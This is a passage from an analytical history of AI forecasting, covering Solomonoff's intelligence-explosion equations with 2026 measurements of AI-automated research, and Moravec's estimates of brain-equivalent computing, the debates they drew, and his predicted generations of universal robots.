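A λ below 1 represents stepping on toes, and a β above 0 represents fishing out. Solomonoff's version has λ = 1 and β = 0. By the same algebra as before, for large c, the community now grows at a rate proportional to c^((1+λ)/(1+β)). There is still an infinity point if this exponent is more than 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. So the argument still holds if diminishing returns are weak enough.

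Diminishing returns in computer hardware are strong enough to make the second equation historically wrong. Solomonoff attributed hardware's steady improvement to a community of fixed size, but as Ord points out, Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going, so the improvement came from a growing community.

For AI software, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of λ/β, the returns to research effort, of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If the ratio stayed that high after machines had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. However, the estimates come from limited data on past research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that researchers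 can't make again, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

Diminishing returns matter even more for Solomonoff's scenario of a century's inventions in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a much milder speed-up, a century of technological progress in a decade, would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. Its conservative scenario still far exceeds this requirement, with effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after machines match human researchers.

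In his second afterthought, Solomonoff argued instead that a machine n times as large would be more than n times as productive. That amounts to a λ above 1, which the standard equation rules out. His reason is plausible, but it concerns how a machine might be organised, and he offered no measurements.

### The time each improvement takes

The equations also treat every improvement as immediate, so a better chip can be bought as soon as a better researcher designs it. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each loop, from better researchers to better machines and back, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the loop always takes some minimum time, however short, growth can be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

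Solomonoff's example requires an implausibly fast feedback loop long before growth becomes infinite. By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, computing per dollar is doubling every two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They expect software to give faster feedback, but even training a leading model can take three months or more.

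Experiments also need computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If they can't, a growing number of artificial researchers will have to wait for computers to test their ideas, and better software alone will not cause an intelligence explosion. Attempts to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing have been inconclusive. Solomonoff's loop partly avoids this problem because it makes computing cheaper, but the researchers must still wait for the new chips.

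Human population is one case in which growth of this kind went on for a very long time. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more technology and more technology feeds more people. The population then grows in proportion to its own square, as c does when it is large. Kremer found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over history. Since about 1970, however, the population has fallen below such a curve. A model that predicts infinite growth at a finite date can therefore fit the data well for a long time and still be useless for predicting that date.

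### Measured acceleration in 2026

AI companies have been automating their own work task by task, whereas Milestone E suggests that machines would become able to do research all at once. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in the company's research organisation for each day that a person worked. If an agent's day contributed as much as a researcher's, c would be about 4 and progress would be four times as fast. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very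 little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts.

The research tasks that AI agents do badly matter more as agents take over the rest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability*, making AI researchers cheaper, the only improvement that Solomonoff's equations include, cannot by itself keep research accelerating if some tasks still need people. The share of those tasks also has to shrink fast enough.

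Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the loop is now. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no additional people or computing, and multiply three effects:

- Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort goes with about 1 per cent more efficiency.
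- A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability.
- Each point on the index makes AI research more productive by an amount that they have to estimate.

The acceleration can sustain itself only if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent, and rising, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and people's reports of their own productivity are weak evidence. Still, Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. AI speeds up AI research, as Solomonoff expected, but in 2026 the effect is probably too weak to accelerate progress without more people and hardware.

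### Whether theory was the bottleneck

Solomonoff's own equations suggest that an early theory would have helped less than he implied. If Milestone E had come in 1995, thirty years before the starting point of his example, ten thousand machines would have cost almost $18 billion, and the $10 million a year he assumed would have bought very few of them. The infinity point would have come in about 2032, only four years sooner. Most of the intervening time would have been spent waiting for prices to fall, though a much larger budget would have shortened the wait.

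By 2026 hardware was no longer the main obstacle to artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert researchers at about their present running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies employ thousands. The research community would then grow several hundredfold or more almost at once, instead of by a tenth in the first year as in Solomonoff's example. So he was right that software could be the harder part. But the software that now does some of this research consists of language models that their developers trained further on tasks whose results a computer could check, and it did not come from a general theory of problem solving.

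He was more accurate about Milestone D. While Lenat was starting to enter common sense by hand, Solomonoff wrote that the meanings of words vary too subtly with context for people to program them all. He considered learning essential to any system that understood English, and thought a machine should learn meanings from examples, as a child does. Language models later learned English from examples.

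### How the paper was received

The paper seems to have attracted little attention. It appeared in Human Systems Management, which few AI researchers would have had reason to read, and it is not among the few predictions from the period that Muehlhauser found. In 2026, Ord still counts it as part of a "little-known earlier literature" by computer scientists. He points out that in recent economic models of AI research, as in Solomonoff's, better computers increase the supply of researchers.

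Researchers who study intelligence explosions know Solomonoff's model. Sandberg reproduces its equations in his survey, and the philosopher Thorstad names Solomonoff with Good among the founding figures of AI who defended the idea of a singularity. Moravec later extended the model and, according to Ord, showed that computers need not improve exponentially for it to reach infinity. It is enough for each generation's speed to rise with the square of its number, so that the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first, but a rise in direct proportion to the number is too slow.

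## Moravec's estimates of when computers would match the brain, 1974 to 1998

Moravec tried to calculate the price of hardware with the computing power of a brain, rather than guess it as Solomonoff did. He estimated how much processing a brain does, found what that much computing cost, and projected the fall in prices to the date when somebody could afford it. He did this several times between 1974 and 1998. Over those years his estimate of the brain's processing rose a hundredfold and his predicted dates moved decades later, but the larger estimate explains only part of the delay.

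### A million laboratory computers

Moravec recalls that he began by comparing the number of switching operations in a brain with the number in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second for the brain. He first wrote this up in 1974. The standard machine in AI laboratories, the PDP-10, ran at about 1 MIPS, so by his estimate the brain was a million times faster. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) derived the same factor in two other ways.

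Moravec started with vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated the eye as a camera with a million points. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges, and he assumed the eye handles ten images a second. The visual system would then perform 10,000 of these operations every second. A carefully written program on a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He allowed a factor of ten for work a program could skip, which left more than 100,000 machines for vision alone. He later added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, which brings the total for the whole brain to roughly a million PDP-10s.

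Moravec also compared the whole brain with the whole computer, using the number of different states that each could move to in a second. He assumed that the brain's 40 billion neurons were each either firing or not, and could change once a millisecond, which makes 40 × 10^12 bits per second. Every microsecond, a PDP-10 carries out one of 32 instructions on one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations, which makes 27 million bits per second. Moravec reduced this to at most 10 million because many sequences of instructions have the same result. The ratio is about four million, which he simplified to one million. The calculation compares what the two could do if every change of state were useful, but nobody knew how much of the brain's activity was useful.

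In 1976, a small computer almost as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in large quantities, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a brain by 1986. In his 2004 account, he remembers proposing an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars over ten years, which is closer to what the machines would have cost at 1976 prices.

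Moravec argued for spending the money by analogy with flight. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", since a powerful engine let designers fly bad aeroplanes and learn from them instead of having to get the aerodynamics right before they left the ground. He also claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in AI and lacked only the machines to run them.

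McCarthy called this claim "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, and he proposed a way to test it. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to do everything the visual system does with one image. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed was all the machine lacked, he should have been able to show human-level vision in slow motion.

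This is a good objection to the claim that the solutions were known, but a weaker one to the claim that researchers need fast machines to find solutions. In the version of the essay he sold to Analog magazine, Moravec described his work on a vehicle that steered by television camera. The program took minutes to process each image, and he often had to run it on tens of images to find out whether a change had helped. Many of his ideas for improving it would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so a single trial would have lasted days or weeks. He could have run such a program once, as McCarthy suggested, but he couldn't have developed one with trials that slow.

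The essay has since gained admirers, including Samuel Albanie, who worked on computer vision at Oxford until 2021. That year, a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed the methods he had designed by hand. In a passage reprinted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), he describes finding that Moravec had explained this outcome 45 years earlier. The blogger who reprinted it thinks computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

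By 1978 Moravec had become more cautious about the hardware. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) forecast that a $10 million general-purpose computer would have the power of a brain by the start of the twenty-first century. He dated intelligent machines separately, by comparing engineering with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. On this pattern, he wrote, "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010". Two gaps of thirty years are weak evidence for a third, and the match with evolution depends on which inventions one picks.

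### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children*, published in 1988. He wanted a part of the nervous system whose job people understood well enough to program. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it detects edges and movement and robot vision programs do the same. He used it again in his 1998 paper, where Moravec gives the arithmetic in full:

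1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. A computer therefore needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match it.
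4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, which is 100 teraops.

The 1988 book already put the retina at 10^9 operations per second, so only the step from retina to brain changed. According to his 2004 account, Moravec first scaled up by the number of neurons, using a factor of 10,000, and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The change raised the estimate tenfold without any new evidence about what brains compute. Both factors are also quite uncertain. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. It describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a retina of that thickness measuring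 a full centimetre square would make the ratio of volumes 30,000. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, written two years later, Moravec called the step from retina to brain a risky extrapolation.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for a program that does the brain's job efficiently. Simulating the brain itself would take far more computing power. Dividing 100 million MIPS by 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to imitate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce the combined function of a group of a thousand neurons, as an edge detector reproduces the output of a patch of retina.

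Moravec offered two checks on the figure. The first used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose machine running at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for a person. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two about equal, as they were. But he had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, one-third would have seemed plausible too.

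His other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of the brain's speed, the same ratio computer buyers had settled on over the decades. Moravec suggested that the ratios match because people choose computers that work at a human pace. This check is better than the one from chess because the synapse count doesn't depend on the retina, but one byte per synapse was a guess.

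Ralph Merkle of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989). He also allowed 100 operations for each of the million fibres but assumed that the retina repeats them 100 times a second instead of ten. He scaled up by neuron count, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. He noted the good agreement with Moravec, but this adds little support because both used the same method on nearly the same inputs. When Merkle instead counted synapses and multiplied by how often they operate, he got 10^16.

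### From the brain to a date

To turn an estimate for the brain into a date, Moravec plotted how much computing power a fixed sum bought each year since 1900, using data from about 150 machines. Mechanical calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and electronic computers a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. According to Moravec, the computing power a fixed sum could buy doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

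Personal computers costing a few thousand dollars passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS, about a million times more, or 20 doublings away. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every year, an affordable machine would match the brain's estimated power around 2017. Doubling every 18 months would move the date to around 2027, and every two years to around 2037. Moravec predicted the 2020s, slightly later than his fastest rate implies, which leaves some room for a slowdown.

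Moravec spent several pages on whether the trend could last. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, engineers published many articles on why progress was about to stop. Manufacturers then found shorter wavelengths of light, better insulators and better ways of removing heat, often from research that had gone unused in laboratories for years. In 1996 similar warnings appeared about details of 0.1 micrometres and factories costing a billion dollars. Moravec expected the industry to overcome these obstacles too, and named devices that switch single electrons as one candidate. The experts' earlier mistake was a reason to discount their new warnings, but it gave little reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

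His forecasts of hardware parity can now be set side by side:

| Forecast made in | Processing by the brain, per second | Machine expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 operations | A few billion dollars, about ten years later, with an Apollo-scale effort |
| 1976 | That of a million PDP-10s, about 10^12 instructions | $1 million in 1986 |
| 1978 | The same | $10 million by about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations | $10 million before 2010, and $1,000 by 2030 |
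| 1998 | 10^14 instructions | $1,000 in the 2020s |

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^14 delays parity by ten years, and waiting for the price of a matching computer to fall from $10 million to $1,000 delays it by twenty. Moravec's dates therefore depended more on how much he thought anyone would pay for the computer than on his estimate of the brain's power.

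Moravec also expected some delay between affordable hardware and machines with human abilities. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) put humanlike competence in $1,000 computers forty years away, or about 2038. The paper from around the same time predicted suitable computers in the 2020s. Using the paper's date as his forecast for human-level machine intelligence would therefore place it ten or more years too early.

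### Whether *Mind Children* predicted human-level machines by 2010

Many people believe that Moravec predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2010. The claim spread in part through a 2021 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued against forecasts based on the computing power of brains. To give an early example of the method failing, he had an imaginary Moravec announce in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. The blogger Scott Alexander then repeated the claim as fact in a review of the debate, which the page *Hans Moravec* reproduces.

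The book's forecast for 2010 is conditional and concerns hardware. Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 teraops. If the rate of improvement continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed "before 2010" and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. That 10,000-fold drop in price over twenty years means the price halves every 18 months. He forecast intelligence at the start of the book, writing "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1988), which means by 2038.

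Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had probably misread the book. He took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Others pointed to a heading in the book, which puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing ten years pass. But the book already gives 2030 as the date for the cheap machine, so the later date was not a revision of the 2010 estimate.

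Yudkowsky's reading has some support. Moravec did believe that computing power sets the pace for AI, so he might have expected the first human-level machine as soon as a laboratory could buy the hardware. Robots could then take another 28 years to become common. But Moravec says in his 2004 account that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him. He had given up on the $10 million machine as a route to AI before the book came out. In the 1998 preface, he also summarised the book's forecast as humanlike performance in forty years on personal computers, though he remembered their price as $10,000 instead of $1,000. Earlier readers understood the forecast in much the same way. One complained in a note from August 1995, in biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, that the prediction of humanlike robots by 2038 is more dream than reality.

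Online lists of failed predictions have added to the confusion. AGIRecord's *moravec-1988* marks the forecast as closed and wrong, and attributes to the book a sentence in which Moravec is "confident" that exponential growth will produce "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010". It gives no page number, and the quotation contradicts both the book's opening and its dated sentence about hardware. Moravec's 1978 essay, with its "truly smart machines", is better evidence for a 2010 forecast. By 1999 he expected much less by that year, and in *Rise of the Robots* he forecast robots with the mental abilities of a lizard by 2010 and human-level machines by 2040.

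### Computing or knowledge

Moravec's strongest evidence that computing power determines how fast AI progresses was the history of his own field. The computers running AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. A research group could spend $10 million on a machine in the mid-1960s, but only $10,000 in the late 1980s. After 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, so they got faster. By 1997 they exceeded 100 MIPS, and programs could recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess was an exception that he thought supported his argument, because computer companies had lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout this period and the programs had steadily improved.

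The journal that published the 1998 paper also published comments on it, with Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) argued that this evidence was selective. Progress in chess, vision, speech and handwriting had followed computing power, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought them limited by computing. They had chosen problems they thought limited by how much knowledge their programs contained, where faster machines would not bring matching progress. This is the argument from DENDRAL and Cyc, and it implies that Moravec's examples, though accurate, are not evidence about the rest of intelligence.

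Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human cleverness is unconscious and needs teraops of processing and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec agreed that acquiring all this knowledge might not speed up with the hardware. Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor" under current conditions, though other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, for instance if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight.

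Hanson had also asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec objected at first that the political fallout would cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic the remaining researchers would still be ahead. Five days later Moravec replied with a simple model.

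In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation with support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The field starts with 1,000 researchers and $200 million a year. Moravec then dismisses some of them and gives more computing to the rest:

| Researchers kept | Computing for each | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
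|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

Dismissing 99 per cent of the field would gain only six years, because prices fall so fast that everyone would soon have computers as powerful as those of the ten who remained. Spending the saved salaries on computers as well would gain about one more year. Moravec also did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years. He wrote that progress needs a lot of trial and error, and that luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets".

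The model predicts when the hardware will be good enough. It answers Hanson's question about dismissals only by assuming that the researchers will have finished their work by then, which is what Moravec needed to show. Hanson replied that a complete model would include how many trials AI requires and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

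Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, thought that Moravec put too much emphasis on speed. The Fifth Generation project had advertised its logical inferences per second, he wrote in the same commentary, and "not much came out of it". He thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while the computers used in AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of up to a hundred million. That is a fair reply to those who, like McCarthy, thought the old machines were adequate, but Duch had already agreed that speed was necessary.

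Language models later blurred the line between computing and knowledge, because the amount of text that they can learn from depends on computing power.

### Who would pay for a supercomputer

In 1998, the largest experimental supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain by Moravec's estimate. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade, well before the 2020s. But these machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners needed them for physical simulations that nothing else could do. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", Moravec asked, when millions of real humans were available? He concluded that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

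Some of Moravec's readers thought the hardware was even closer. In *Building a brain, revisited*, the programmer John Nagle (1990) took a figure of 10^14 bits per second from *Mind Children* and priced a brain made of parts available to order. He assumed that each arithmetic operation produced 64 bits, so 1.6 trillion operations per second would be enough. About 8,000 of a new Motorola chip, housed in eight cabinets, could do that for $32 million. He admitted that "we have no idea how to program such a piece of machinery". Nagle's design would need 50,000 chips and cost about $200 million to reach the book's figure of 10 trillion operations per second. In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested using reprogrammable chips at $20 each to build the equivalent of Deep Blue's special circuits. He put the cost at under $6,000 plus a good desktop computer, and considered the rest "merely"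 a small matter of programming.

Both proposals count what the chips could do if all of them were always doing useful work. Moravec knew from experience that a real program could fall far short of that. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but the processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the speed of two ordinary workstations.

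David Villa, another commentator, attacked the premise about money. He thought spending $20 million to show that a machine could have human-level intelligence was no stranger than spending far more to test a theory in particle physics. If $20 million came close to human level, he argued, $30 or $40 million might exceed it, and the machines could then design cheaper and better ones themselves. Moravec answered that the true cost would be hundreds of millions at least, and that nobody outside "a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" expected AI to produce anything worth that much. Physicists, he said, had been in the same position until the atomic bomb. Because waiting brought exponential gains and spending more brought only proportional ones, he preferred to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

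Moravec was right that funders in 1998 would not devote a $20 million computer to developing "one ersatz-human", but this was a weak basis for a forecast, and his own paper contained a reason to doubt it. He pointed out that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied. He imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, processing large sets of training examples and distilling the results into programs for cheap machines. The buyer of such a supercomputer gets far more than one ersatz-human, because the cost of training is spread over every copy sold. Moravec saw that competition might change what funders were willing to spend, and mentioned that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, but he expected the big money to come from robots. In the 2020s companies spent vastly more than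 $20 million on computers for AI, mostly for programs without robot bodies.

### The retina as a yardstick

Sandberg, who later surveyed models of the singularity, criticised the brain estimate in the most detail. He doubted that the retina is representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is a highly optimised structure that repeats one pattern and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing.

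Sandberg also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons, since tissues differ too much in structure for a comparison by volume to be meaningful. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. That conclusion was mistaken, because Moravec had multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, and a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 gives a lower estimate for the brain, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. If Sandberg's neuron counts are the right guide, Moravec's estimate was too large.

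Moravec didn't mention the slip in his reply. He defended using volume on evolutionary grounds, arguing that an animal needs about as much material and energy for two small neurons as for one twice the size, so evolution should favour the most computing per cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. He conceded that the retina might still be a misleading sample. His figure for the brain would be too high if the retina is unusually tightly packed, which it may be because vision matters so much and the retina must be thin enough to let light through. The figure would be too low if the need for transparency ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

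Sandberg based his other estimate on the cortex instead of the retina. He grouped its 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 neurons each and rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 pulses a second each, they carry 10^16 pulses a second. At one instruction per pulse, that is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure and the same as Merkle's count of synapse operations.

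Moravec rejected this way of counting altogether. He argued that the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts are arranged, and that what matters is the final result, "not the fuss in doing it". Evidence from the retina partly supports this. A billion instructions per second can reproduce the edge and motion signals of 100 million neurons, or only ten per neuron. Moravec used the same reasoning to answer Paul Hughes, who wanted to raise the estimate at least a hundredfold to allow for computation in microtubules, tiny structures inside each cell. He said he had started from what the whole retina does, so his figure already included anything microtubules contribute to vision. Duch added that there was no evidence of microtubules computing anything. Moravec's argument fails only if the retina produces results that nobody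 has noticed, or if the cortex works in a way that has no counterpart in the eye.

The figures in this exchange range from 10^12 to 10^16 operations per second. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the lowest figure would put hardware parity ten years before Moravec's date and the highest ten years after it. Sandberg also tried to fit Moravec's price data to a hyperbola, which, like Solomonoff's curve, reaches infinity at a finite date. He reported that the growth seemed to be "just superexponential".

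## Selection and industry as drivers: Moravec's universal robots and de Garis's evolved circuits

Moravec's dates for hardware parity left open who would write the software for a humanlike machine and who would pay for it. He expected engineers to find the software by trial and error, as evolution had found the human mind, and customers to pay for each improvement by buying better robots. If he was right, nobody had to wait for the general theory that Solomonoff wanted, or write down common sense as Lenat's team was doing. The argument runs as follows:

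1. Evolution produced human minds by trial and error, through a chain of small changes that each left a working animal.
2. Engineers can retrace that path in similar small steps, and have been doing so about ten million times as fast.
3. Companies keep developing what sells, and a slightly more capable robot sells better than the one before.
4. The market will therefore lead robots from simple chores to the full range of human abilities.

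The selection argument is that a faster process of trial and error can repeat what evolution did, and the industrial driver is the commercial competition expected to pay for it. Moravec set out both most fully in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he wrote that this path demands "no great theories or insights", though they might help. He considered intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because each step towards them was likely to benefit the people who made, sold or used it. Vinge also held that competition makes intelligent machines unavoidable.

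### Why Moravec started with robots

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls the result as a shock. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained in 1991, when Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

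Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They didn't notice this before computers arrived because they could compare themselves only with each other, and they overlooked how impressive their eyesight was because everybody has it.

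Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. To illustrate the gap in arithmetic, he compared William Shanks, who spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong, with a computer that produced more than a billion digits in 1989. His estimate for perception has much weaker support because it depends on extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain.

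Chess and sight differ in their input as well as in their age as skills. A chess program receives the exact position of every piece from a keyboard, while a robot has to work out what is in front of it from large amounts of noisy data. "Reasoning" in this comparison means only reasoning about problems that somebody had already stated precisely, which computers did easily. Moravec put common sense, which expert systems lacked, with perception among the things computers did a million times worse than people.

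Moravec thought this made robotics the best route to intelligence. He told Hanson in 1998 that designers of ordinary computers can avoid the hard parts because a person at the keyboard can supply data from the physical world and act on the results. Robot designers have to work on those parts, and any progress gives their product a commercial advantage.

### Four generations of universal robots

In the 1991 essay, Moravec predicted four generations of "universal robot", a mass-produced machine that owners could program for many physical jobs, just as they programmed personal computers to handle many kinds of information. *Rise of the Robots* (1999) added estimates of the computing power each generation would need and kept the dates of 2010 for the first and 2040 for the last.

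| Generation | Animal | MIPS (1999) | Period (1991) | What customers would be paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | Simple chores such as dusting, deliveries and taking out the rubbish |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | A robot that adapts to its surroundings and that its owner can train |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 2020–2030 | A robot that learns new jobs quickly, by imitation and rehearsal |
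| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Any physical or intellectual work, including research and management |

Moravec explained the differences with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot follows a fixed list of steps. If it bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, it will do so every time, and the owner has to move it or ask the manufacturer for a fix.

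The second generation has alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the right or left hand, and a number for how desirable each one is. A collision lowers the number for whatever the robot has just done, and completing a task efficiently raises it. After enough collisions with one hand, the robot switches to the other.

Moravec's third-generation robot first practices cooking a meal many times in a simulation, so that it makes mistakes there, such as hitting a cabinet with its elbow, instead of in the kitchen. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program. Reasoning programs of the 1990s handled symbols that meant nothing until a person interpreted them, but the simulation would connect the symbol for a cup to the cup in the robot's hand.

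The simulation is the most demanding part of the plan. To rehearse in an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot must already know what cupboards probably contain and how hard to turn a tap. By 1999 Moravec also wanted the robot to model people's beliefs and preferences, so that it could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. He expected this to take thousands of programmers, along with robots that gathered experience. Much of the work would be the same as Cyc's, so his plan only postponed the problem of common sense to the third generation of robots. Language models later acquired a good deal of this knowledge from text, without robot bodies.

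Moravec was most specific about the first customers. He planned to sell a basketball-sized "navigation head" with cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer, which he compared to the brain of a guppy. Owners of industrial vehicles could attach it to their existing machines, and he counted 10,000 automated carts, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklift trucks that might use it. The income and experience would lead to a $1,000 robot vacuum cleaner with perhaps a hundred million potential buyers. Manufacturers would then add arms for dusting and picking things up, until they had a universal robot. He named no comparable product or market size for the later generations of robots, whose development would depend on sales of the earlier ones.

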